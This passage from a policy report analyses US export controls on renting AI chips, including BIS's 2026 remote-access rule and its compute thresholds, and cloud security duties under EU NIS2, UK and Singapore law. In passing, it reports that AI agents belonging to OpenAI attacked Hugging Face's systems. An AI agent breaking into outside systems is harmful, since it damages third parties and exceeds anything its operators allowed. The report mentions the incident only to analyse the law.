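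On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, replace it at some point and not enforce it in the meantime, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The research firm Kharon reported that BIS's reasons included a diplomatic objection to "downgrading" dozens of countries to second-tier status. The decision came two days before the general deadline and eight months before the main security duties were due, so operators never faced enforcement of those duties.

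The text nevertheless stayed in the regulations. BIS sent a final rule rescinding parts of it to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Supplement No. 10, with its detailed security duties, was still in the published code in August, although the government had promised not to enforce them. Pillsbury, another law firm, describes companies making "risk-based decisions" about what to follow.

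The announcement also created confusion about older rules. On May 31, 2026, BIS had to clarify that a license requirement from November 2023 still applied to foreign subsidiaries of companies based in Macau or a Group D:5 country (Crowell & Moring, 2026). BIS could have avoided some of this confusion by publishing the announcement with a list of the provisions that remained in force.

On November 19, 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the regulations that implemented the AI Diffusion Rule and stated that the agency had never enforced them. Morrison Foerster describes the repeal as covering "most" of the rule and lists two surviving parts: an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of US controls over foreign-made advanced chips. Neither imposes a security duty on data centers.

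### What remains of the Data Center VEU

The AI Diffusion Rule created the universal and national authorizations and Supplement No. 10, so all three almost certainly ended with it. The supplement could not have worked in its old form anyway, because several of its paragraphs depended on the export category for model weights and on a list of allied countries, and BIS deleted both.

It is less clear whether the original October 2024 authorization survives. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an article for investors (Gayed, 2026), reports that BIS removed the Data Center VEU framework from section 748.15, the part of the regulations that governs validated end users. If so, the plans and customer lists that Supplement No. 8 required of data centers no longer have a purpose. But Gayed also says the change removed the program's "caps", which were only added in January 2025.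 Undoing the AI Diffusion Rule alone would restore the October 2024 version, which came from an earlier rule. An operator would need to check the amended section before relying on the authorization. The older branch of the program, for approved buyers such as chip manufacturers, does not depend on the AI Diffusion Rule.

It is also unclear whether any data center ever received the authorization. Only 15 weeks passed between the two rules, which left little time under the original terms for an operator to write its plans, obtain its government's assurances and win a unanimous vote. BIS's statement that it never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule makes it unlikely that anyone operated under Supplement No. 10, but it does not rule out an approval under the October terms. The government had at least prepared for shipments to universal and national VEUs, because the Census Bureau created customs codes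 for them, C76 and C77.

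## The two US rules of 2026 on remote use of AI chips

While BIS left the AI Diffusion Rule's security duties unenforced, it issued two narrower rules on who may use American chips over the internet. The first took effect on January 15, 2026, and applies when an exporter sells chips to China. The second took effect on November 19, 2026, and applies mainly to data centers in other countries that rent chips to Chinese companies. Both rules depend on someone identifying a data center's customers.

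### Selling H200-class chips to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to review applications to export advanced chips to China with a "presumption of denial", so it refused them unless it had a strong reason to approve. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 is well within both limits, with a TPP of about 15,824 and bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second, while AMD's MI325X only just qualifies. The change covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. A sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia is still subject to the presumption of denial.

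Several of the required certifications concern trade. For example, the total TPP of a product that goes to China and Macau may be at most half of what US customers have received. If US customers had bought a million H200s, up to 500,000 could go to China. Five certifications concern the people who will use the chips and the place where the chips will be:

- *Barred users.* The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and no barred party will get remote access to them.
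- *KYC procedures.* The applicant obtains a description of how the ultimate consignee, the company that will receive the chips, keeps barred parties out. It sends the description to BIS.
- *Remote users.* The applicant lists the intended IaaS customers that are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or that have their headquarters or ultimate parent there.
- *Trained models.* If the recipient rents out the chips, the applicant verifies that neither the recipient nor its customers will transfer model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS's permission. They also may not give a barred party remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips.
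- *Physical security.* The applicant describes how the recipient protects the site.

For a Chinese cloud, the list of remote users would include almost every customer. A company that leases whole clusters to five AI laboratories could easily supply the list, but one from a cloud with thousands of small accounts would be out of date within days, and the rule sets no schedule for updating it.

The restriction on weights is even harder to apply. Chinese developers often publish their models' weights for anyone to download, including users not named in any license application. On a plain reading, a developer that trained such a model on these chips would need BIS's permission before publishing the weights. The data center could not reliably enforce this, because customers control their own files and a large encrypted file leaving the cluster could be a model or a backup. The ban on remote access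 is also hard to enforce, because the operator of a public chatbot cannot tell whether a user works for the military.

### Who vouches for whom

The exporter signs the certification, so an American chip company has to vouch for a Chinese data center and, in part, for customers it has no contract with. The company will get most of its information from the data center's operator, which wants the chips. BIS plans to routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but this will probably be difficult in China.

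The rule is much stricter about the chip than about the recipient's security. Before export, the exporter must pay an independent laboratory in the United States to test a sample from each shipment and confirm the performance specifications that the manufacturer publishes. The laboratory may not have a financial stake in the sale, and BIS can disqualify it at any time. No independent party has to examine the data center, so the exporter can rely on the recipient's own account of its security.

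The rule's summary says that the recipient must have "demonstrated sufficient security procedures", but the certification requires only a description of physical security. It sets no cybersecurity standard, so the Chinese data center does not have to patch its servers, isolate its tenants, keep logs or report a break-in. This undermines the rule's purpose, because a barred company could gain access to the chips or copy a model by breaking into a lawful tenant's account. The KYC requirement also has no minimum content, so a one-page description might satisfy it.

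In January 2025, BIS wanted data centers in friendly countries to meet the FedRAMP High security controls before they could receive chips under the validated end user program. A year later, it did not ask data centers in China for a cybersecurity plan. The comparison is a little unfair, because BIS reviews each Chinese application separately and can attach stricter conditions to a license. But exporters and the public can't tell from the rule what those conditions will be.

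The Bureau of Industry and Security expected 100 more applications and 28.3 more hours of paperwork a year, or about 17 minutes per application. That might be enough time to fill in a form, but hardly enough to obtain a foreign company's KYC procedures, list its customers and check what they may do with their models.

Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes a heated debate in industry, the administration and Congress over whether the conditions are too weak or so strict that they make sales practically impossible. Both complaints have some merit, because the security conditions would do little to stop a careless buyer, while the supply and testing conditions could block a sale even when the buyer is harmless.

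### Why renting was outside the rules

US export controls traditionally apply when an item, software or technology moves, but a chip rented remotely stays where it is. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS concluded in January 2009 that selling computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations. BIS repeated this view in 2014.

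BIS had already restricted sales of chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, as its guidance of May 31, 2026 confirmed. But that guidance dealt with buying, so a subsidiary could still rent the chips from a local data center that had imported them lawfully.

BIS calls the November rule "a logical extension of existing controls". It attached the new duty to the supply of the chip rather than declaring that renting out a chip is an export, so whether a company may ship a chip to a data center now depends partly on whom the data center will serve.

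### How section 744.24 works

The new section 744.24 of the export regulations requires a license when several conditions are met:

1. Someone exports or reexports an advanced chip, or transfers it within a foreign country. The section also covers servers containing such chips and related software and technology.
2. That person has "knowledge" that the chip will be used in a data center that provides a significant amount of computing power to certain companies.
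3. Those companies have their headquarters, or the headquarters of their ultimate parent, in Macau or in Country Group D:5. For this purpose, China includes Hong Kong.
4. The amount exceeds an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000.

"Knowledge" is as broad here as in the 2024 proposal, so a chip supplier that sells to a data center in Malaysia cannot protect itself by never asking about the data center's customers. BIS also expects data centers and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, which includes checking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or Group D:5. This check is broader than the license requirement. For example, a Chinese investor with a tenth of the shares would not normally make a company's ultimate parent Chinese, but the provider still has to look for such stakes.

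The rule applies to data centers anywhere outside the United States, so it covers a provider in Norway with a large Chinese customer. The official text covers data centers "wherever located", although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the restrictions as applying to data centers in arms-embargoed countries.

The duty to get a license can also arise long after the chips arrive. Suppose a data center imports 2,000 H100s for European customers and two years later wants to rent half of them to a company in Shanghai. Because this is a change of use, the owner, operator or other party making the transfer needs a license. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the company now holding the chips had no part in the original sale, so the buyer of a used cluster should ask who will rent it.

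Export law often exempts foreign products with only a small share of US components. This exemption does not apply here, so a foreign manufacturer cannot avoid the rule by building American chips into its own servers.

BIS will review license applications case by case. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported before the release that the rule would prevent Chinese AI firms from using advanced chips in other countries. The published rule is milder because it does not restrict smaller rentals and BIS can approve larger ones.

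### How many chips the threshold allows

Dividing the threshold by a chip's TPP gives the number of chips a provider can rent out before it needs a license. For an H100, the TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824:

12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758.3

A provider can therefore rent out at most 758 H100s without exceeding the threshold. For newer chips, the table uses Nvidia's published speeds. It leaves out the higher speeds Nvidia advertises for data containing many zeros, because the TPP formula does not count them. The newer systems come in racks of 72 GPUs.

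| System | TPP per GPU | GPUs needed to exceed the threshold | Whole servers or racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 759 | 95 servers of eight |
| GB200 NVL72 | 40,000 | 301 | 5 racks |
| GB300 NVL72 | 60,000 | 201 | 3 racks |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 140,000 to 200,000 | 61 to 86 | 1 or 2 racks |

The range for Vera Rubin reflects Nvidia's separate ratings for training and inference. If the higher figure counts, one rack exceeds the threshold. The threshold therefore allows a medium-sized cluster of 2023 hardware but only about one rack of 2026 hardware. BIS may intend this, because the newer rack can do as much work as the older cluster, but the threshold will affect more customers as providers replace old chips.

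At $2 per chip-hour, 759 H100s cost about $1.1 million a month. At 40% utilization, they would need 39 days to perform 10²⁴ operations and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶, the usual reporting threshold. The rule therefore covers customers far too small to train a leading model, including some who only want to run one. Under the earlier assumptions for a model with 100 billion parameters, the same cluster could generate about 32 billion tokens a day, enough for around 3 million people using 10,000 tokens each per day. BIS intends Section 744.24 to restrict both the training and the running of advanced models.

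TPP measures speed, so the threshold does not appear to account for how long the chips are rented. A Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for a day would exceed it. One that rents 700 for a year would not, although it could do about 320 times as much computing. A limit on total operations would better reflect what a customer can train, but a TPP threshold is easier to administer because the provider knows from the order whether it needs a license.

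BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers" so that companies can't avoid the rule by dividing a rental among buildings. These are sites networked so that they can share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Three linked sites that each rent 300 H100s to a Chinese company have a combined TPP of about 14.2 million, which is over the threshold. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves these customers from the rest.

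A customer could still stay below the threshold by renting 700 H100s from each of two unrelated providers.

It is also unclear whether to add together the computing power that several Chinese customers use at one data center. In its introduction to the rule, BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" in one passage and for "companies" in another. If ten unrelated customers rent 100 H100s each, none comes close to the threshold alone, but together they exceed it by almost a third. An operator would be safer counting them together.

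### Existing services and exceptions

A data center that was already providing this much computing power before November 19 must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, to continue. An application sent in early February would probably be too late. A data center that continues without a license may "face future export restrictions", which suggests that BIS might cut off its supply of new chips. This is a serious threat to a growing company but a weaker one to a company that already has all the chips it wants.

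The public can comment until January 19, 2027, about four weeks before that deadline. Affected companies may therefore have to apply for licenses before they know whether BIS will change the threshold or the definition of linked data centers.

One exception covers "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows each user. BIS considers them less of a security threat. The exception protects a large and ordinary use of accelerators, but providers will struggle to verify that a customer qualifies. The classifiers in the 2026 experiments could tell training from inference, but they could not use that distinction to tell a recommender system from a chatbot. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, develops both. A customer could declare a cluster for recommendations and use it at night to train a language model. The provider could obtain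 a written declaration, restrict the cluster to approved software and investigate large changes in power use or traffic. However, a customer with root access could bypass the software restriction.

The rule also requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. This requirement applies regardless of who rents the chips. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if BIS receives the required reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption covers only this country requirement, so an American cloud with a data center in Malaysia would still need a license under section 744.24 to serve a large Chinese customer.

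### Megaspeed and the difficulty of checking owners

It can be hard to say which country a customer belongs to. Stan calls Megaspeed, which bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, a Singapore company, while Johnson calls it Chinese. Both could be reasonable, because a company can have its registered office in one country and its real decision-makers in another.

Most public information about the case consists of allegations. US officials suspect Megaspeed of passing on Nvidia chips, according to Stan. Johnson cites reports that a Megaspeed associate helped broker $12 billion in chip deals with Nvidia and that some of the chips may have gone to China. A headline in The Information refers to more than $7 billion in chip sales to China. The two amounts may measure different things, and neither comes from a finding by a court or regulator that Megaspeed broke the law.

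Investigators would have to answer three separate questions. The first is whether chips physically left the country that was supposed to receive them, which an inspector can investigate by counting chips and checking serial numbers. The second is whether a Chinese company controlled Megaspeed, in which case Megaspeed may have needed a license to buy the chips at all. The third is who used the chips. If Megaspeed kept them in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese companies before November 19, 2026, the renting alone was not necessarily illegal, given BIS's position since 2009.

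The amounts also show that the new threshold would exempt little of such a business. At $270,000 for a server with eight H100s, $12 billion would buy about 355,000 GPUs, nearly 470 times the number needed to exceed the threshold. An operator of that size could not plausibly claim to have overlooked its largest customers.

The harder cases concern ownership. Suppose a data center in Malaysia receives an order for 1,000 H100s, which have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million. The table gives a likely reading of the rule for six possible customers.

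| Customer | What the provider must find out | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company | Who is at the top of the ownership chain | Yes |
| Singapore reseller with a customer in Beijing | Who will use the machines | Yes, because indirect access counts |
| Singapore developer training a model for a Beijing company | Who commissioned the work | Probably, because the rule covers computing power provided "for" such a company |
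| Singapore company with a 30% Chinese shareholder | Whether the shareholder controls it | Probably not, if others are in control |
| Singapore company owned by a Chinese citizen who lives there | Whether the owner is acting for a company in China | Probably not, if the owner acts alone |
| Singapore company whose owner secretly holds the shares for a Chinese company | The private agreement behind the shares | Yes |

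A company register would be enough in the first case if it listed each parent company accurately. It would help little with the reseller or the commissioned model, because the relevant facts are in commercial contracts. The provider would have to ask for those contracts and for a promise not to pass on access. In the last case, the register would mislead the provider, which would need other evidence.

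The most useful evidence is often about money and behavior. A year-old company with six employees and no products has no obvious way to pay $1.4 million a month, so the provider should ask for its bank statements and its investors' names. The provider would also have reason to ask questions if the customer's engineers logged in mainly from Shanghai or a Hong Kong company paid the customer's invoices. Both could be innocent, since a Singapore startup may employ contractors in Shanghai and many international companies pay bills through Hong Kong. The provider should therefore ask before it delivers the machines, and again when the customer's owners change.

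The rule gives providers a reason to do this work but also a reason to stop early, because they may lose a valuable customer if they find that it has a Chinese parent company. BIS can partly counter this with its broad definition of knowledge, although it must then prove that the provider ignored a warning rather than missed it.

### The case for the November rule and the objections

The government mainly argues that controls on shipping chips achieve little if the companies they target can rent the chips elsewhere. BIS is concerned that Chinese companies could use the computing power for better weapons, cyberespionage or disinformation.

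The rule should make large, open rentals much harder. Operators of the biggest data centers depend on a steady supply of American chips, and few would risk losing it for one customer. BIS can also pressure governments, and has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. The threats may encourage better enforcement, but they could also damage relations with countries whose investigators' help the United States needs.

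The January rule weakens the case somewhat. It allows BIS to approve exports of hundreds of thousands of H200s to China, while the November rule requires a license before a Chinese company can rent 759 of them in Malaysia. An H200 in Malaysia is probably easier to control than one in China, because US officials may be able to visit it and, as Egan and Heim pointed out, the provider can switch it off. The two rules can be consistent if BIS uses licenses to monitor rentals, but not if it readily approves exports to China and refuses nearly every rental abroad.

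The cost to providers will depend on how BIS handles applications. A provider that rents 1,024 H100s to a Chinese company could avoid applying for a license by reducing the order to 758 chips, which would cut its revenue from that customer by 26%. If the customer then rented the rest from another provider, the rule would have cost the first provider money without reducing the customer's computing power.

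If Chinese companies cannot easily rent American chips, they may buy more from Chinese manufacturers, which would give those manufacturers money to improve. A data center that loses a Chinese customer may quickly find a replacement when accelerators are scarce, so the lost business is likely to be more serious for companies that built data centers specifically for Chinese demand.

Legal uncertainty is a stronger objection. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier Chinese rentals "contestable". A company that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions when it signed a five-year contract has good reason to object if BIS now suggests that the rental was already illegal. Wiley's lawyers read the rule as narrowing the old position without completely overturning it, so companies still have to work out how much of it still applies.

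The rulemaking process has added to the uncertainty. An interim final rule takes effect before the public can comment, which stops companies from rushing deals through but also from pointing out mistakes in advance. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. BIS has to answer thousands of practical questions about the rule but may not have chosen its wording. It could reduce the uncertainty by publishing examples of linked data centers, acceptable ownership checks and qualifying recommender systems before February.

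### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could give BIS clearer authority by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to cover foreign persons' remote access to items under US control. BIS could then regulate the rental of a chip directly, without having to base its case on the chip's sale, transfer or changed use.

That would matter most inside the United States. Section 744.24 concerns chips that go to overseas data centers, so it appears to leave a gap when a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia or Texas. Those chips have never been exported, and renting them out does not count as an export. A government worried about what the company trains should worry about both domestic and overseas rentals, although it can investigate a data center in Texas much more easily than one abroad.

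The House passed the bill with bipartisan support in January 2026, but the Senate had apparently not voted on it by early December. Like the Cloud Security Act, it will lapse on January 3, 2027 if Congress has not passed it. If passed, it would mainly give BIS the power to write new rules. BIS would still have to decide which customers and how much computing power to cover, and providers would still have difficulty finding out who owns a customer.

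### Does nationality reveal malicious use?

A rule about headquarters lets a provider directly detect only one of the four kinds of malicious tenant, the customer whom the law bars from using the machines. An ownership check is appropriate there because the nationality of the customer or its parent company makes the rental unlawful. The check gives almost no information about whether a tenant will commit a crime.

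The check would not have flagged most of the earlier incidents. The cryptocurrency miners on AWS and the members of Storm-2139 used the accounts and keys of genuine customers, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, an American company. A fraudster who rents eight H100s to write phishing emails uses only about 1% of the threshold, so the check would not flag them even if they had a Chinese passport.

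The rule also covers many harmless customers. A Chinese hospital group that rents 800 H100s abroad to analyze medical scans would need a license, while a company from a friendly country could rent 8,000 for a dangerous project without one. This is a serious fault if the rule is meant to catch misuse. It is less serious if the rule is meant to limit the total computing power available to companies that the Chinese government can pressure or recruit, because BIS then has less need to judge each project. But the exception for recommender systems shows that BIS also cares about the type of work, which is much harder for a provider to verify than a customer's address.

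The checks could still help modestly with crime, because a provider that knows who owns, pays for and uses its largest clusters has someone to contact when it receives a complaint. That would require the provider to identify every large customer to the same standard, including those with American or Singaporean addresses.

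## Cloud security duties in the EU, the UK and Singapore

US export rules apply to a foreign data center because it uses American chips. The EU, the UK and Singapore can regulate a provider directly if it operates or sells services on their territory, whatever chips it uses. The EU's rules are in force. Singapore's parliament has passed a licensing law, but its start date has not been set. The UK is extending older rules to data centers.

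### Which providers the EU covers

The main EU law is *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, which each member state has to write into national law. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) adds technical requirements for cloud companies, data centers and several other digital businesses. It applies directly and took effect on November 7, 2024, according to The National Law Review.

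NIS2 generally exempts small companies, meaning those with fewer than 50 employees and either a turnover or a balance sheet of at most €10 million. GPUs are so expensive that a company with few employees can exceed both financial limits. At $2 per GPU-hour, a provider with 64 GPUs earns about $1.1 million a year and would usually be exempt. One with 1,024 GPUs earns $17.9 million and may own $35 million worth of servers, so it would count as medium-sized even with ten employees. NIS2 classifies medium-sized cloud companies as "important" and large ones as "essential", and authorities supervise essential ones more closely.

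The definition of cloud computing could cause disputes. It requires remote access to a "scalable and elastic pool" of shareable computing resources. A neocloud that leases one fixed cluster to one customer for three years might argue that its service is neither elastic nor shared. The company housing the servers would probably still be covered, because data center services are a separate category.

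A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in a member state where it offers services. If it doesn't, any member state it serves may take legal action against it. Providers must also register their names, contact details, internet addresses and the countries they serve. But NIS2 does not require a license, so authorities cannot use it to reject a careless provider before it opens.

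### What they have to do

NIS2 lists ten kinds of security measure, including backups, encryption and staff training. A provider must choose measures that suit its risks, taking account of current technology, cost and its size. The Commission's regulation is more specific but still leaves many decisions to the provider.

| Area | Main duty | What the provider largely decides |
|---|---|---|
| Logging and monitoring | Detect attacks from unusual incoming and outgoing traffic, and protect logs from tampering | How long to keep logs |
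| Access | Control access by people and by programs, with extra login checks where appropriate | Which logins need a second check |
| Patching | Install security updates within a reasonable time and avoid creating new problems | What counts as reasonable |
| Network separation | Allow only necessary connections and keep administration on a separate network | How to divide tenants' networks |
| Supply chain | Put security terms in contracts with direct suppliers | The exact terms |
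| Testing | Test regularly, for example with configuration checks or penetration tests | Which systems to test, and how often |

The access duty could have exposed the dashboard key that SemiAnalysis found in its audit. The EU regulation explicitly includes programs in the access policy, so an inspector would have had reason to ask about a key that no employee held.

The patching duty is weaker because it sets no deadline in days, so a provider could try to defend monthly updates. The regulation also does not specify how to separate tenants on a shared GPU server. The regulation draws partly on ISO 27001 and, like that standard, relies heavily on the provider to assess its own risks.

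Some duties apply only where they are appropriate or feasible. A provider that skips one of these must record its reasons, and an inspector can challenge them. A small company can sometimes substitute another measure, such as extra logging if it has too few employees to divide sensitive tasks among them.

### Reporting an incident

A provider that discovers a significant incident must send an early warning within 24 hours, stating whether it suspects a malicious act. It must send a fuller notification with an initial assessment within 72 hours of discovery, and a final report, including the likely cause, within a month of that notification. The authorities should respond to the early warning within 24 hours where possible.

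The regulation defines "significant" for cloud providers. Any one of several conditions is enough, including these:

- The incident could cost the provider more than €500,000 or 5% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower.
- A cloud service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes.
- Service is limited for more than an hour for over 5% of the provider's EU users or over a million of them, whichever number is smaller.
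- A suspected malicious act compromises data connected with the service.

If a tenant escaped from a container and read another customer's files, the incident would meet the last condition, even if only one customer was affected. It is less clear whether a provider must report stolen access to AI models. The customer bears the loss unless the provider refunds it, so the financial condition may not apply. The provider might have to report the theft only if the thief also reached the customer's data.

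These deadlines are too long for reporting to stop the theft of a model. The reports can still help other providers, because the 72-hour notification must include any available technical signs of the attack and authorities can warn other companies.

### Inspections and fines in the EU

Under NIS2, authorities can inspect an essential provider without waiting for a problem. They can visit sites, make random checks, order independent audits, scan systems for weaknesses and demand evidence that a policy is working. A security scan could include much of what SemiAnalysis did. Authorities act against important providers only after they receive evidence or another indication of a violation. This is a significant gap, since a medium-sized neocloud could run a badly configured cluster for years before anyone complained.

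An authority that finds a violation can order the provider to fix it, warn affected customers or publish the details. It can also appoint a monitoring officer at an essential provider for a limited period. If these orders fail, the authority can seek to have the chief executive temporarily banned from managing the company.

The authority can also suspend a provider's certification or authorization, or ask the responsible body to do so. This is only useful if the provider has one, and NIS2 itself does not license cloud providers.

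Each member state must allow fines of at least the following maximum amounts, whichever figure is higher:

- Essential providers: €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover
- Important providers: €7 million or 1.4% of worldwide turnover

In both cases, the percentage exceeds the fixed amount once turnover passes €500 million. Below that, the fixed amount is the maximum, so a medium-sized provider with an annual turnover of €18 million could be fined up to 39% of that amount, although authorities have to consider how serious the violation was and whether the company cooperated.

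### Whether EU law makes providers look for malicious customers

NIS2 mainly protects the service. It requires providers to manage risks to the networks and systems they use, and it defines an "incident" as an event that compromises data or services. A customer who cracks stolen passwords on rented GPUs may not compromise anything belonging to the provider or its other customers.

A regulator could try to read the rules more broadly. The Commission counts everyone with access to a provider's systems as a "user", which seems to include tenants. It also expects providers to monitor outgoing traffic, and the regulation lists the use of system resources among the things a provider might log. A provider that follows these rules will have records that could reveal a tenant scanning thousands of outside machines. But neither text clearly requires the provider to investigate that tenant, answer the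 victims' complaints or close the account.

| Malicious tenant | Does NIS2 require the provider to look for them? |
|---|---|
| Attacks the provider or its other customers | Yes |
| Uses a stolen account | Partly, through access controls and monitoring |
| Opens an account under a false name | No explicit identity check for cloud customers |
| Attacks outsiders or commits fraud | Only indirectly, if monitoring reveals an attack |
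| Is legally barred from using the chips | No |

The July attack on Hugging Face illustrates the difference. If NIS2 had applied to both Hugging Face and a cloud provider hosting OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face would have had to report the break-in. The cloud provider might have had nothing to report, because its own service was working normally.

NIS2 includes an identity rule for domain names. Companies that register them must collect each holder's name, email address and telephone number, have procedures to verify this information, and answer justified requests for it within 72 hours. The rule applies even to someone who buys a domain name for a few euros, but NIS2 has no equivalent for a company that rents 1,024 accelerators for $1.5 million a month.

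The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 prohibits a general obligation on hosting services to monitor what customers store or to search for illegal activity. A targeted duty to identify large customers would probably be easier to reconcile with that ban than a duty to monitor everything they do.

NIS2 also lets providers voluntarily report cyber threats and near misses to the authorities without taking on new duties by doing so. Member states must help companies exchange warnings about attackers and their methods. These provisions could support a consortium like the one Kelly and Saade proposed for US clouds, although EU data protection law would limit how much members could share about a customer. Like the US law on sharing cyber threats, the provisions offer little help with a barred company that quietly trains a model.

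### Changes under discussion in Brussels

In June 2026, the EU's legal database still listed the December 2022 text of NIS2 as current. The European Commission's draft Digital Omnibus, published on November 19, 2025, would amend parts of the directive. Among other changes, it would let companies report an incident once through a single EU portal. This would reduce paperwork but would not add a duty to check customers.

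The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) is also a proposal, so providers do not have to follow it unless the European Parliament and member states adopt it. Its introduction begins with the rapid growth in demand for computing power. An act about computing infrastructure would be a natural place for a rule on large accelerator rentals, if lawmakers wanted one.

### The UK's bill

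The UK's Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 cover cloud computing services, except those of small companies. The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would also make data centers an essential service and revise the duties of digital service providers. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026) reports that the government introduced the bill on November 12, 2025, and that it had its second reading on January 6, 2026.

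*Regulating data centres*, a 2026 article by the law firm Gowling WLG, described the bill as still in the House of Commons and likely to receive Royal Assent later that year. Most operators would still have time to prepare after that, because the government plans to bring the duties into force through secondary legislation and still has to write codes of practice.

Capacity's *New UK cybersecurity bill targets data centres, MSPs & supply chains* reports that the government's April 2025 plans covered data centers with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site for its own use. A laboratory with 6,400 H100s in its own 8-megawatt building would therefore be exempt, while a company that rented out the same chips would not. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 1 megawatt supports at most about 800 of these GPUs. That is close to the 758 H100s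 that a provider can rent to Chinese companies without a license under the November US rule, but the UK threshold applies regardless of who the customers are.

Capacity reports that data center operators would have to follow the Cyber Assessment Framework of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and provide evidence of their security controls and management. As in the EU, they would have to report serious incidents within 24 hours and send a fuller assessment within 72 hours. They would also have to notify customers who might be affected by an incident, which matters to an AI developer whose models are on the affected servers.

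The bill also covers large and medium-sized managed service providers, which run IT systems for other companies. techUK's *What are the key areas of focus of Government's Cyber Security* explains that their access to customers' systems makes them attractive targets. Besides being a cloud provider, a neocloud might fall into this category if it administers clusters for its customers, but probably not if it only supplies bare-metal servers.

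These duties concern intrusions and disruption, so they would not by themselves require a provider to ask who owns a tenant. BCLP's *Meeting the cyber security challenge* notes that the bill would let the government issue further regulations, codes of practice and national security directions. Ministers could use these powers to respond to a serious threat, but an emergency direction is a poor substitute for routine customer checks.

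### Singapore's licenses

Singapore chose a licensing system. Parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on October 7, 2026, with the support of all members (Lee, 2026, *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules with the passing*). Under the bill as introduced in September, the responsible minister chooses when the law takes effect (Parliament of Singapore, 2026, *Digital Infrastructure Bill*). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) will then administer two kinds of license.

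The first license covers security and resilience. *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026), an announcement from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), says this license will apply to data centers that serve outside customers and can power at least 10 megawatts of computing equipment. It will also apply to cloud services that earn an average of at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore. The second license mainly concerns energy efficiency and starts at 3 megawatts.

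These thresholds could miss a substantial AI cloud. Suppose a neocloud runs 4,000 H100s in its own 5-megawatt data center and rents all of them to foreign companies. At $2 per GPU-hour, it would earn about $70 million a year, none of it from users in Singapore. It would need the energy license but apparently not the security license.

The thresholds make more sense for the law's main purpose, which is preventing outages. In October 2023, a cooling failure at a Singapore data center disrupted banking services for more than 12 hours, and about 2.5 million payment and cash machine transactions failed.

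Security licensees will have to protect their sites and systems, plan for disasters and report certain incidents to IMDA. The details will follow in regulations and codes of practice. MDDI's *Public Consultation on the Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026) says IMDA will accept existing certificates as evidence where possible and write separate codes for cloud providers and for data center operators that house other companies' servers. These operators will not be responsible for customers' equipment outside their control. This is reasonable, but a cloud company renting space in the data center may be too small to need its own security license.

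Singapore's main guidance is voluntary for now. *IMDA Issues New Guidelines for Cloud Services and Data Centres* (Lee, 2025) describes advice to check all employees' backgrounds and investigate outside service providers. *Singapore passes Bill to tighten security, sustainability rules for major data centres* (Zaidi, 2026) reports that mandatory baseline requirements will replace voluntary standards. Existing operators will have six months to apply for a license after the law takes effect, and can keep operating while IMDA considers their applications.

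Under the bill, data center operators will have to report ownership changes from a threshold of 5%, despite objections from companies that wanted a higher one. The bill's security duties do not include a similar check on the customers who rent the machines. The abandoned US rules for overseas data centers also focused more on owners than on customers.

Singapore could correct this without passing another law. The bill lets IMDA attach "any conditions" to a security license, for all licensees, a class of them or a single company. IMDA could therefore require large GPU clouds to identify their biggest customers, if those clouds need a license. To change a condition on its own initiative, IMDA has to give reasons and allow at least 28 days for objections. A licensee could ask IMDA to reconsider and then appeal to the minister.

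### What regulators can inspect and how they can punish

| | EU | UK | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal position | NIS2 and the Commission's regulation are in force | The 2018 rules cover clouds; the bill would add data centers | Parliament has passed the law; duties begin after the minister sets a date |
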